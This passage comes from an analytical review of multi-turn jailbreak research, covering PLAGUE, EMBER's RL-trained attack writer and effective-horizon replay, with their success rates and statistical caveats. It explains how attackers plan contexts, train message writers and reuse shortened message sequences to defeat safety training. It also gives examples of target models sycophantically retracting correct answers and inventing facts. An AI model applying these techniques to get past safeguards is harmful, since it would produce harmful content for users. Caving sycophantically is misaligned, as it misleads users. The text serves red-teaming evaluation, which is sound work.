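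Planning changes the context. On o3, it barely changed the rate, which went from 59.0% to 58.2%, a difference of less than two goals in 200. On Opus 4.1, it raised the rate from 25.7% to 31.0%. Showing the planner examples from the library then added 8.0 points on o3 and 0.8 on Opus 4.1. The examples affect the attack through the plan, so the planning row alone does not establish that context made no difference on o3. Together, the two steps added 7.2 points on o3 and 6.1 on Opus 4.1.

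Bhuiya and colleagues rank the library examples as the second most important component on Opus 4.1, after backtracking. This ranking holds for the graded average, where the examples added 3.4 points and planning added 2.9, but in binary ASR, planning comes second by a wide margin.

A second set of comparisons on Opus 4.1 replaces components instead of adding them. With PLAGUE's own planner in both versions, changing the final-query method from GOAT to Crescendo raised binary ASR from 31.0% to 46.7%. The researchers do not state whether the Crescendo version used the library, but the gain is about 15 points either way, because GOAT with the library scored 31.8%. Keeping Crescendo but replacing ActorBreaker's planner with PLAGUE's raised the rate from 39.1% to 46.7%. That 7.6-point difference on Opus 4.1 is not negligible, although Bhuiya and colleagues describe the loss from using ActorBreaker's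 planner that way in a separate comparison of attack diversity.

Changing the final-query method therefore had about twice the effect of changing the planner, but the size of each effect depends on which alternatives the researchers chose. GOAT was unusually weak on Opus 4.1, where Crescendo led it by 21.0 points before either had a planned context. A comparison with a much worse planner could have made the context look more important. On o3, plain GOAT did better than plain Crescendo, so switching from GOAT to Crescendo might have lowered the success rate, but the paper has no result for that switch.

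Sampling error also makes the smaller differences less conclusive, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. If each rate came from a separate sample of 200 independent goals, two versions would have to differ by roughly 8 to 10 points for the 95% confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero. The gains from feedback on o3, from backtracking on Opus 4.1 and from the switch to Crescendo are that large, but those from planning, the library examples and the change of planner are not. This threshold is too strict, because the researchers used the same goals throughout and averaged three runs. The effects of context may well be real, but the evidence for them is weaker.

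### What the comparisons cannot separate

Bhuiya and colleagues added the four components in one of 24 possible orders. Planning came after feedback, so the change of −0.8 points on o3 is the effect of adding planning to an attacker that already receives detailed comments. Planning might have helped more without those comments, for example if a good opening question and a good explanation of a refusal solve the same problem. The library could only be tested after planning was added, because the planner is what uses it.

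Each version also built new contexts, so GOAT and Crescendo did not write their final queries for the same 200 contexts on Opus 4.1, even though the planner was the same. A failure could mean that the attacker found no good query or that the context gave any query little chance of success. The researchers could distinguish the two by saving each prepared context and running both methods against it several times. Their published code should make this fairly easy, although they would also have to delete partial answers to keep the context fixed.

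Context building also uses calls from the shared budget, which leaves fewer for the final queries. After planning, an attacker with six calls has at most five final queries. On o3, those five did almost as well as six messages from GOAT without a plan. If all tries were independent and the planned question always worked the first time, −log(1 − p) per query would have risen by a factor of about 1.2 on o3 and 1.5 on Opus 4.1. A flat overall rate is therefore compatible with a context that made each query somewhat more effective. This calculation is crude, since GOAT's messages build on one another and its earlier turns are themselves a context.

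No version of PLAGUE removes the context while keeping the same way of writing queries, so the results do not cover all four combinations (with and without context, with and without selection) needed to separate the two effects. AutoDAN-Turbo attacks with single messages, but it differs from PLAGUE in too many other ways to serve as the missing baseline.

The library also complicates the budget. It grows whenever an attack succeeds, so later goals benefit from calls the attacker made on earlier ones, and the limit of six excludes those calls. The results for different goals therefore depend on each other and on the order in which the program runs them. The library also stores every question from a successful attack, including the final one. If the attacker receives the last step of the plan as a suggestion, as in the pseudocode, part of the gain from the library may come from a better final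 query.

The reported call counts are hard to reconcile with the success rates. GOAT alone averaged 3.25 calls on Opus 4.1 and succeeded on 14.2% of goals. If every failed attempt had used all six calls, the average would have been above five. Either the averages leave out failed attempts, or many attacks stopped early because the scorer gave a high grade to a reply that the final judge rejected. If attacks stopped early, the scorer's errors ended searches that might have succeeded, and the comparison between versions partly reflects how often the scorer made this error with each one.

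### The plateau after six turns

Bhuiya and colleagues also varied the number of turns on o3, with GOAT writing the final queries. The graded average was 36.7% with two turns, 68.7% with four, 81.4% with six and 80.8% with eight. The gain fell from 32.0 points between two and four turns to 12.7 between four and six, although they describe the growth as linear up to six turns.

With a two-step plan, these totals allow at most one, three, five and seven final queries after one turn of context. If the researchers used that plan throughout, the increase from 36.7% to 81.4% is the paper's closest estimate of how much extra queries help once a context exists. It probably overstates the effect of choosing among queries, because an attack with only two turns has no call left for a final query if its context question fails, and an attack with more turns can also extend the context after partial answers.

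PLAGUE attributes the plateau to the length of the conversation. It reports that the attacker starts to forget earlier turns, drifts from the goal and sometimes makes poor use of the feedback. Another possible explanation is that the goals still unreached after six turns are much harder than the rest, so two more queries rarely help. A tester could test these explanations by giving the extra calls to a fresh attacker that starts from the frozen context. If long conversations are the problem, the fresh attacker should reach more goals than one that continues the conversation.

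Results on other attacks suggest that an attack that plateaus on one target may keep improving on another. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tests an attack that rewrites its prompts using detailed feedback from a judge. On five open-weight models, its average success rate rose only from 84.4% with ten target calls to 86.8% with forty. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a more resistant and much newer model than PLAGUE's targets, it rose from 14% with five calls to 31% with forty.

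PLAGUE's lead over other attacks may also depend on the limit of six calls. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven single-message attacks on the same 200 HarmBench goals, with up to a hundred target calls per goal. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that searches a tree of rewritten prompts had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for one that makes random changes to the request. After a hundred calls, the random-change attack was ahead, with 96.0% to the tree search's 91.5%.

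## EMBER, which trains a model to write the next message for a given conversation

PLAGUE's attacker has to search for a working final query for each new goal, whereas EMBER searches in advance by training a small language model until its messages tend to make the target fail. Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford published EMBER, short for "Eliciting Multi-turn Behavior with Reinforcement Learning", in December 2025.

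The tester supplies a test objective, a judge and, optionally, the first turns of a conversation. EMBER then searches for a distribution of next messages in which a sampled message is likely to trigger the behaviour. In the earlier notation, this distribution gives each query q a probability for a given goal g and context h, and its success rate is the average of p(h, q) over the queries drawn. The trained model gets one try per conversation, so the reported rates are comparable to ASR@1.

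### Three families of methods

Huang and colleagues sort methods for finding such messages by the information they use from the target. Methods based on prior knowledge choose messages without querying the target, so every target gets the same tests. Examples include test conversations written by researchers and messages from an ordinary language model prompted to challenge the assistant's answer.

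Offline methods learn from replies the target has already given, but not from its replies to the messages they are writing. Some train a model in reverse, to guess the prompt from the reply. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to propose prompts that elicit a given behaviour. Huang and colleagues follow this approach and train a reverse model for each target on 140,000 everyday conversations. An attacker that reads the earlier turns and then writes one message is also offline, because it writes that message without seeing the target's reply to it.

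Online methods try candidate messages on the target and learn from the results. PLAGUE's retries would also fit this definition, although its attacker's weights never change. EMBER updates the weights of the model that writes the messages, so what the model learns in one conversation can carry over to others.

### Training on groups of candidates

In each training step, the writer samples 32 candidate messages for the same context, and a reward function scores the target's response to each. The algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares every candidate with its group:

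A = (r − μ) / σ

r is the candidate's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of messages with a positive A and lowers the probability of those with a negative A.

Suppose that 4 of 32 challenges to the tennis answer produce a retraction, and the reward is 1 for a retraction and 0 otherwise. Then μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33, so each successful message gets an A of 2.65 and each failed one gets −0.38. If all 32 fail, they all get the same reward and the writer gets no training signal. This would be a serious problem with a robust target, but the retraction task uses a graded reward, which depends on the probability that the target replies "I made a mistake" or a variant of it. Some messages raise that probability even when the target would still stand by its answer. The tester needs access to the target's output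 probabilities, which is possible with open-weight models.

Each group is a frozen-context test with 32 candidates. The reward is either a probability that the tester can calculate directly or a score for the target's most probable reply, so random variation in the target's replies doesn't affect it. However, the results describe only this setting. A message that would succeed 40% of the time under ordinary sampling counts as either a complete success or a complete failure. Huang and colleagues also cut replies off at 128 tokens and turned off the Qwen3 targets' reasoning mode.

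The writer model, Qwen3-4B, generates a short strategy before each message. On the retraction task with Mistral as the target, giving the writer model the test objective raised the success rate from below 10% to about 40%, and adding the strategy step raised it to almost 80%. Adding example strategies brought no further gain. A writer model twice the size did no better on average across three targets.

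### Three tasks and the saturation of static tests

For the retraction task, Huang and colleagues took 73 conversations from *MT-Bench-101* (2024), a benchmark of 1,388 dialogues across 13 tasks. Each of the 73 conversations starts with a factual or commonsense question and its answer, as in the tennis example.

The preference task uses 20 conversations from *MultiChallenge* (2025), in which the user mentions a preference or a need within the first three turns. In one, the user dislikes brown and every shade of it. The trained writer asks which colours would suit the kitchen cabinets, and Qwen3-8B lists soft beige first. The jailbreak task uses 574 harmful statements and has no prior context, so a one-message attack is an ordinary single-turn attack.

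The static tests in the comparison are the fixed user messages from MT-Bench-101 and MultiChallenge. Such tests can lose their value quickly. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) notes that frontier models now score above nine out of ten on MT-Bench, an early set of 80 two-turn questions. *One Battle After Another* (2025) explains that models become overly optimized to fixed sequences of user messages, and that recorded conversations don't show how a model's own replies would have changed the conversation. When MultiChallenge came out, every frontier model scored below 50% on it despite near-perfect scores on older multi-turn tests.

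Huang and colleagues found that models released within a year of MT-Bench-101 had saturated its retraction tests. They argue that newer models still make these errors, but in response to different messages. (Static jailbreak collections could become outdated in the same way.)

### Results for one and two messages

The table gives success rates in percent. The untrained writer is Qwen3-4B given the same instructions as EMBER's writer. The EMBER figures are averages over three training runs.

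| Task and method | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retraction** | | | | | |
| Static tests | 20.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Untrained writer | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Offline reverse model | 23.3 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| EMBER, one message | 58.0 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 35.2 | 18.3 |
| EMBER, two messages | 35.6 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 43.8 | 20.6 |
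| **Preference** | | | | | |
| Static tests | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Untrained writer | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Offline reverse model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EMBER, one message | 16.2 | 18.7 | 15.3 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| EMBER, two messages | 25.0 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 13.2 | 16.2 |
| **Jailbreak** | | | | | |
| Untrained writer | 6.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Offline reverse model | 18.2 | 5.7 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
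| EMBER, one message | 65.2 | 59.5 | 74.3 | 96.0 | 89.1 |
| EMBER, two messages | 66.0 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 30.1 | 28.3 |

The retraction task gives strong evidence that the choice of query matters. Llama 3.1 and the two smaller Qwen3 models passed every static test, yet a single message from the trained writer made them retract in 35% to 52% of the conversations. The untrained writer never got retractions in more than 3%, so the gain comes from training and not from the instructions. The contexts are short and were not designed to weaken the target.

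On the preference task, static tests beat both versions of EMBER for Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 8B. Averaged over the five targets, static tests succeeded in 25% of conversations and the better version of EMBER in 19%. The abstract's claim that static tests find "few or even no failure cases" is therefore too broad. Static tests may have done better because the contexts differ. MultiChallenge conversations can run to ten turns, but Huang and colleagues keep only the first one to three for their own methods, so the static tests may have more text between the preference and the last question. With 20 conversations, one changed result also moves a rate by 5 points.

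The paper's headline success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% match the averages from picking whichever version did better on each target. Picking the better version after seeing the results is a mild form of best-of-N selection. The one-message version alone averages 41.8%, 14.6% and 76.8%.

A fair comparison should also count the queries used in training. In the retraction task, the writer trains on the same 73 conversations it is tested on. With 32 candidates per conversation and three passes through the set, the one-message version makes about 7,000 queries to the target, or 96 per conversation. The natural baseline is an untrained writer with 96 tries at each conversation. Its single-try success rate of 1.4% on Llama 3.1 would grow to about 74% if every try were independent and equally likely to succeed. The real figure could be much lower, since some conversations probably have almost no chance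 of success, but Huang and colleagues do not report it. Their results show that training finds messages that work on one try, but not whether it finds more failures than repeated sampling with the same number of queries.

### Why two messages can do worse than one

In the paper's tennis example, the target, Qwen3-8B, names Djokovic as the winner. The writer's first message says that three sources disagree. The target apologizes but repeats that Djokovic won. The writer's next message falsely claims that the target has just admitted being wrong, and adds that the men's tour's official website lists Alexander Zverev as the winner. The target then says it made a mistake and invents a score for Zverev's victory.

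The last message exploits the apology, so the earlier exchange may have helped. A tester could check this by rewording that message to stand alone and sending it directly after the original answer. But across all 73 conversations, the one-message writer did better against this target than the two-message writer, at 51.6% versus 42.0%.

Two messages did better than one for all five targets on the preference task, where the extra exchange also moves the stated preference further back in the conversation. Results on the retraction task were mixed, and the differences on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 32B were about the size of the variation between training runs. On the jailbreak task, the two versions tied on Mistral, but the second message made results far worse on the other four targets. On Qwen3 14B, the success rate was 96.0% with one message and 30.1% with two.

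The two-message writer probably does so much worse because it learned less. It could send something harmless first and then the message that works alone, which would probably still succeed often. Huang and colleagues suggest that with two messages, it is harder to work out which one caused a success. They also suspect that an untrained model mostly writes direct messages, so it rarely produces the indirect openings it would need to learn from.

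The two-message version of EMBER samples 32 candidates for the first message only. Each candidate then gets one reply, one second message and one final reply. Both messages receive the same A, so a poor second message reduces the credit given to a good first one. Training never compares two second messages after the same context, so it contains no frozen-context test for the final query. Sampling 32 second messages after every first message would provide one, but it would require 1,024 final replies per starting context instead of 32.

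Later work on trained attackers supports this explanation. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers for conversations of up to five turns. Their average success rate on three open-weight targets was 72.37% when every message received the same credit for the outcome, and 84.96% when individual turns received separate credit, including a penalty for refusals. The turn limit was the same in both cases, so the gain of more than 12 points came from the training signal alone.

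He and colleagues assign credit in successful attacks by deleting one earlier exchange, keeping the final query and sampling a new reply. The attack failed after 47.1% of these deletions. Some of those attacks would have failed even with the full context, because replies vary between samples. The result still suggests that context can matter a great deal to an attacker that has learned to use it.

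*MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker by crediting each message for the target's next reply and the replies that follow. Its successful attacks first succeeded at turn 1.67 on average, compared with 3.06 for an attacker trained only on the score of the final reply. The training objective adds up the scores of all turns, which favours early success, so this result doesn't show that longer contexts are useless. The gap also depends on the judge. With another judge, the averages were 1.43 and 1.56. EMBER's poor two-message results don't show whether context is useful either.

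### What a retraction measures

Retraction is convenient to test because it is harmless, the correct answer is known, and a simple rule can check the reply. It is also easy to trigger in some models. *Who Flips?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single "Are you sure?" led models to change many answers.

A changed answer can be an improvement, and Huang and Zhang (2026) warn in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a single flip rate does not separate corrections from capitulations. Testing only correct answers, as EMBER's retraction task is meant to do, largely avoids this problem. Tests that include wrong answers suggest that small models rarely correct themselves when challenged. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers under pressure but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. *Not One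 Belief* (2026) likewise found that challenges that don't propose a different answer make models abandon correct answers but do not lead them to fix wrong ones.

EMBER's judge in this task looks for phrases that admit an error, which is only a crude measure of the behaviour it stands for. In the tennis example, the target's first answer names the right winner but gets the score of the first set wrong and calls the title Djokovic's third in Australia, when it was his ninth. An apology for those errors would have been justified but could still have counted as a failure. In another conversation, Llama 3.1 responds to a bare accusation by saying it made a mistake about the speed of binary search, then repeats its original answer and adds a confused explanation. The reward encourages this because the writer model only has to make the phrase more probable. Against Llama 3.1, its messages simply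 call the answer wrong and demand an admission. A stricter judge would also check whether the target's final answer is still correct.

String matching has a similar problem in the jailbreak task. The one-message writer succeeded on 90.9% of goals with Llama 3.1 when the reply only had to contain the target statement, but on 59.5% when a judge model had to find that the reply produced or endorsed the harmful content. Some replies had quoted the statement only to condemn it. The main results use the judge model, Qwen3-14B, which is also one of the targets. In hand-checked samples, 90% of the replies it flagged in the jailbreak task and 94% of those it flagged in the preference task were real failures.

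The wording of a challenge can also change which model looks more robust. Huang and Zhang ran a frozen-context test on eleven commercial models, with nine scripted user messages and a control that left the message out. On moral questions, they compared messages that assert the opposite view with messages that dispute the answer without offering another. The model rankings under the two kinds of message were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 2.9 and 15.2 points.

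This matters for EMBER's comparison with static tests, because most of the MT-Bench-101 challenges politely suggest another answer, while the writer trained on Llama 3.1 just demands an admission. Part of EMBER's advantage may come from using a kind of challenge that the benchmark hardly covers. Huang and Zhang also found that the effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where the model's own answers were divided than on those it always answered the same way. The same challenge can therefore be much more effective after one answer than after another, so the best query alone is not enough to describe a target's robustness.

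### One pattern across many conversations

EMBER's writer tends to use a single pattern for each target. Against Qwen3-8B, all of the one-message writer's challenges accuse the target of mixing up two things and demand that it admit the mistake. Against Mistral, they state a different answer in the same format as the original. The 51.6% success rate on Qwen3-8B therefore measures how often one kind of message works, not how many different weaknesses the target has. Extra samples from this writer are also likely to add less than those from a more varied one, so its lead with one query could shrink or disappear at larger N.

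Huang and colleagues trained each of several writers on a single conversation and tested them on the retraction task with Mistral as the target. Each writer was trained on its conversation 219 times, which equals three passes through all 73 conversations. The average success rate was about 30%. This is the best evidence that the writer learns something general, because 72 of the 73 test conversations were new to it. It also shows that a query found after one frozen context can work after many others. But each context is only one question and one answer, so the result may not extend to the longer contexts in multi-turn attacks.

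The success rate varied widely with the training conversation, and training on all 73 was more efficient. But different conversations led to different patterns, so training several writers separately could reveal more of a target's weaknesses.

Patterns carry over less reliably between targets. Among writers trained against Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-8B, the one trained against Mistral had the highest success rate on its own target and transferred worst to the others. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* similarly found that, with scripted challenges, the most effective kind of pressure on each model was among the least effective on the other. Reusing EMBER's saved messages on a new model makes them another static test, and a low success rate may only mean that the new model has a different weakness.

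## Effective-horizon replay, which removes early turns and reruns the rest

EMBER and PLAGUE both search for a message that works after a given context. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) instead start with attacks that have already made progress and remove context. They delete the earliest user messages, send the rest in a new conversation, and check whether the attack still makes as much progress. The study appeared in October 2026, and four of its target models are from that year.

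The remaining messages keep their exact wording, but the target answers them afresh, so the study fixes the user messages and not the transcript. Suppose an attack has user messages q1, …, qT, and the judge gave the reply at turn j a score v(j). For each k from 1 to j, the tester sends only the last k messages up to turn j and calls the new final score w(j, k). The effective horizon is the smallest k that recovers the original score:

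H = min { k : w(j, k) ≥ v(j) − ε }

Here ε is the largest loss of score the tester accepts. Dividing H by j gives the effective-horizon ratio, which makes attacks of different lengths comparable. A ratio of 1 means the replay needed every message.

One of the study's examples is a five-turn attack whose replies scored 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. In a new conversation, the last message alone scored 4, and the last two together scored 5. The horizon is therefore 2 and the ratio 0.4. If the researchers had tolerated a one-point loss, the horizon would have been 1 and the ratio 0.2. They used a tolerance of zero in a later experiment with the same scale, but do not state which tolerance they used for their average ratios.

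The procedure only removes messages from the beginning, which can make the horizon too long. For example, a user might ask who won a tennis final, ask whether the target is sure, claim that three sources disagree, and then cite an official website, after which the target retracts its answer. The last challenge might work directly after the opening question. But if it doesn't mention the match, it makes no sense without that question, and the tester can keep the question only by keeping everything in between. The horizon would then be 4, even if the two middle messages were unnecessary.

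### What the average ratios imply

Wei and colleagues measured the horizon of successful attacks from two methods. X-Teaming (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses several language models to plan a conversation, write the messages and score every reply from 1 to 5. When a score falls, another component rewrites the message, and the attack ends when a reply scores 5. *TROJail* (2025) trains an attacker on whole conversations, with extra rewards for useful intermediate turns. Both methods used the same 200 goals and at most five turns per attack. The target was Llama 3.3 70B for X-Teaming and Llama 3.1 8B for TROJail.

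For successful two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. A two-turn attack has a ratio of 0.5 if the final message alone was enough and 1 if the replay needed both messages. If f is the share of attacks with a ratio of 0.5, the average is 0.5f + (1 − f) = 1 − f/2. The final message alone was therefore enough in about 54% of these attacks with X-Teaming and about 64% with TROJail.

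Effective-horizon replay tests the same final query with and without its context, a comparison that the PLAGUE experiments lack. In more than half of these two-turn attacks, the target still failed without the opening exchange. However, each attack had already succeeded once, so the result describes only final queries that worked. The average query that an attacker writes after one turn of context could depend on that context much more.

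Few X-Teaming attacks in the first sample succeeded at exactly the fifth turn, so Wei and colleagues ran 1,500 goals and obtained 111 such attacks. On average, these needed 2.6 of their five messages, a ratio of 0.51. The average doesn't show whether most attacks needed two or three messages, or whether 61% needed only the last message and 39% needed all five. In the second case, the context would be useless for most attacks and essential for the others.

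Five-turn attacks needed more of their history than two-turn attacks in absolute terms, about 2.6 messages compared with 1.5, even though the ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.51. Part of that fall arises because the lowest possible ratio is 0.5 with two turns and 0.2 with five. If every possible horizon were equally common, the average ratios would be 0.75 and 0.60.

Attacks that never succeeded had similar ratios when the researchers measured the horizon at the turn with the highest score. Among X-Teaming attacks that peaked at a score of 4, the average ratio was 0.73 when the peak came at turn two and 0.53 when it came at turn five.

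### A single noisy replay favours short horizons

The effective horizon is the smallest k that passes. Because replies and judgments vary from run to run, a short sequence can pass by luck, and the results for longer sequences then have no effect on the horizon. The table shows two invented five-turn attacks, assuming one independent replay for each k. Earlier messages have no effect on the chance of recovering the score in the first attack, while each additional message raises that chance in the second.

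| Chance that a replay recovers the score | Last 1 | Last 2 | Last 3 | Last 4 | All 5 | Average ratio | No horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages have no effect | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.51 | 33% |
| Every earlier message helps | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 0.53 | 2% |

Both averages are close to the 0.51 that Wei and colleagues observed, although the full context quadruples one attack's success rate and does not change the other's. The tester therefore cannot tell from the ratio how much the context contributes without also knowing the success rate at each length.

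The share of attacks without a horizon would distinguish the two cases. An attack has no horizon when even replaying all its messages falls short of the original score, which can happen because the target writes new replies. Wei and colleagues treat the horizon as undefined in such cases but don't report how many there were or how the averages handle them. If the averages leave them out, the 54% and 64% are shares of the attacks that some replay recovered. For example, if the horizon were undefined for a fifth of successful two-turn X-Teaming attacks, the final message alone would have been enough in only 43% of all successful two-turn X-Teaming attacks.

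Noise can also lengthen the horizon. An attack enters the sample because it reached a high score once, perhaps by luck, and each replay has to match that score. The size of either bias in this study is unknown.

A model's reply to the same request can vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the judge's label changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable next word, 5% to 12% of requests received different labels across seeds, though part of that variation came from the judge.

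These were plain requests, which the models mostly refused. Within each model, the requests it complied with more often tended to have less stable labels. Labels for messages from successful attacks may therefore vary more than Larsen's figures suggest, and one replay per length is weak evidence about any single attack.

The judge also affects the horizon. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* uses GPT-4o to score X-Teaming and a trained classifier to score TROJail. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared both types of judge with human labels on 596 replies. The trained classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, while three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. A judge will reject short sequences that worked if it misses harmful replies, and accept sequences that failed if it flags acceptable ones. The difference between 0.73 and 0.68 could therefore come from the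 judges, the targets or the attacks.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the horizon depends on the judge and the tolerance, and they suggest repeating the replays or using several measures of progress. With repeated replays, a tester could report the success rate for every k and define the horizon as the length of the shortest sequence whose success rate is close to that of the full conversation. In the invented example, the horizon would be 1 for the attack whose context has no effect and 5 for the other, unless the tester accepted a large drop in success rate.

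### Discovering a query and making it work

Earlier turns can help the attacker discover the final query, and they can also make that query work. Replay measures only the second effect, because the tester reuses the attacker's later messages after deleting the earlier ones.

In the tennis conversation, the attacker might have learned from the target's answers to the vague challenges that it needed to name an authoritative source. In that case, the message citing the official website may work without those challenges, although the attacker would not have written it without them. But a final message that exploits the target's earlier apology, as in EMBER's tennis example, may need the apology in the conversation to work.

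Wei and colleagues make this distinction and warn against treating the removed turns as useless. X-Teaming's attacker reads the conversation so far and the judge's scores before it writes each message, so the remaining messages may contain much of what it learned from the deleted ones.

In Rahman and colleagues' tests against a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 19.5% with a limit of two turns to 92.7% with eight, then fell to 87.8% with ten. X-Teaming had ten plans per goal and no rewriting in these runs. The last two messages of a successful attack may often be enough to repeat it, but an attacker limited to two turns rarely found such messages on this target.

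Every extra turn adds context and another chance for a reply to score 5, so the rise does not measure discovery alone. Rewriting is closer to query selection because it gives the attacker more tries without raising the turn limit. With seven turns and ten plans, one round of rewriting raised the success rate from 70.7% to 92.7%. A second round raised it to 97.6%, but with three or four rounds it was 90.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 goals, so the changes after the first round would amount to a few goals.

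For a defender, the number of turns an attacker needed to find an attack is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to repeat it. An attacker who saves the last two messages can retry them with two calls to the target, however long the original search took.

Other experiments suggest that history can also make a final query succeed. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a role-playing attack called STAR, then removed its accumulated history so that it became a series of single-turn queries. This lowered the success rate on Llama 3 8B by 25.5 points. The full attack reached 94.0% on the same model and benchmark, so the version without history probably still succeeded on about two-thirds of goals.

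In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept the final query fixed and shortened the recorded history before it. The target complied less when they cut text from each earlier scene. However, it complied more when they kept only the last scene than when they kept the last two. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation can act as noise once the opening is removed.

Success therefore may not rise steadily with k. An effective horizon of 1 does not guarantee that the last two or three messages would also work. The smallest passing k is the length of one sequence that worked, so longer sequences need to be tested separately.

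History length also affects how a target represents its own reply. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examined five successful Crescendo conversations on Llama 3 8B and a hardened version of it. The researchers gave each model the last k exchanges, with all replies unchanged, and used a classifier to label the model's internal representation of each token in the final reply as harmful or benign. The share of tokens labeled harmful usually dropped sharply when they added one exchange before the last, and tended to fall further as they added more. This is consistent with short effective horizons, but the final reply was already written, so the experiment did not test whether the target would have produced it from the shortened history.

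### Continuing failed attacks from three starting contexts

A short horizon could also help an attacker whose conversation has failed. It may have come close at some point and then lost ground. Wei and colleagues tested three places from which to continue:

- the full failed conversation;
- its highest-scoring turn, with all the history that led there;
- the same turn, with only the shortest sequence of messages that recovered its score.

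If no shorter sequence recovered the score, the last method kept the full history up to that turn.

The experiment tested two attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, on six targets using 159 HarmBench goals. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024) introduced ActorBreaker, which Bhuiya and colleagues also compared with PLAGUE. Each attempt ran for up to five turns, and failed attempts received up to five more. The table gives the total percentage of goals reached.

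| Attack and target | After the first five turns | Full conversation | Best point, full history | Best point, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X-Teaming** | | | | |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9 | 34.0 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 33.9 |
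| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 63.5 |
| **ActorBreaker** | | | | |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.1 | 57.9 | 57.2 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 60.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.3 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.4 | 46.5 | 45.9 | 50.3 |

With X-Teaming, the extra turns added an average of 8.8 points from the full conversation, 10.5 from the best point with full history, and 17.4 from the best point with shortened history. With ActorBreaker, the gains were 14.2, 14.2 and 19.2. Returning to the best point therefore helped little by itself, and shortening the history did better in all twelve comparisons. On GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming reached 18 more goals from the best point with full history and 32 more with shortened history.

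Each comparison is a single result on 159 goals. The smallest advantage of the shortened history over the full one is three goals, for ActorBreaker on Qwen3. The shortened history also did better when the initial attack lasted two, three or four turns. On Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, it already did better after one additional turn.

### Whether the three contexts had equal budgets

All three methods had the same number of additional turns, but finding a shorter sequence requires extra calls to the target. The appendix counts these calls, averaged over the goals that the initial attack had failed to reach:

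| Attack | Full conversation | Best point, full history | Best point, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 17.07 | 16.64 | 16.34 |
| ActorBreaker | 6.13 | 6.14 | 8.56 |

For ActorBreaker, shortening the context used about 39% more calls than returning to the same point with full history. The full-history version gained 14.2 points from 6.14 calls, or 2.3 points per call. At that rate, the 2.4 extra calls would have added 5.6 points, slightly more than shortening's 5.0-point advantage. Later calls usually add less than earlier ones, so this calculation probably overstates the effect of the extra calls, but the ActorBreaker results are still weak evidence that a shorter context is better.

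The X-Teaming comparison is much fairer, since shortening used slightly fewer calls on average. It often succeeded sooner, which offset the extra calls for replays. Shortening can still use more calls on an individual goal, because it uses both the continuation calls and the replays when the attack keeps failing. A stricter test would cap the total calls for each goal and let the other two methods use their spare calls for further attempts.

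The replays may also help by giving the attacker new replies to its best messages. Some replays could score higher than the original, and *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* does not say whether a replay that reaches 5 immediately counts as a success. If it does, part of the gain comes from repeated sampling and would appear even if the shorter context had no advantage.

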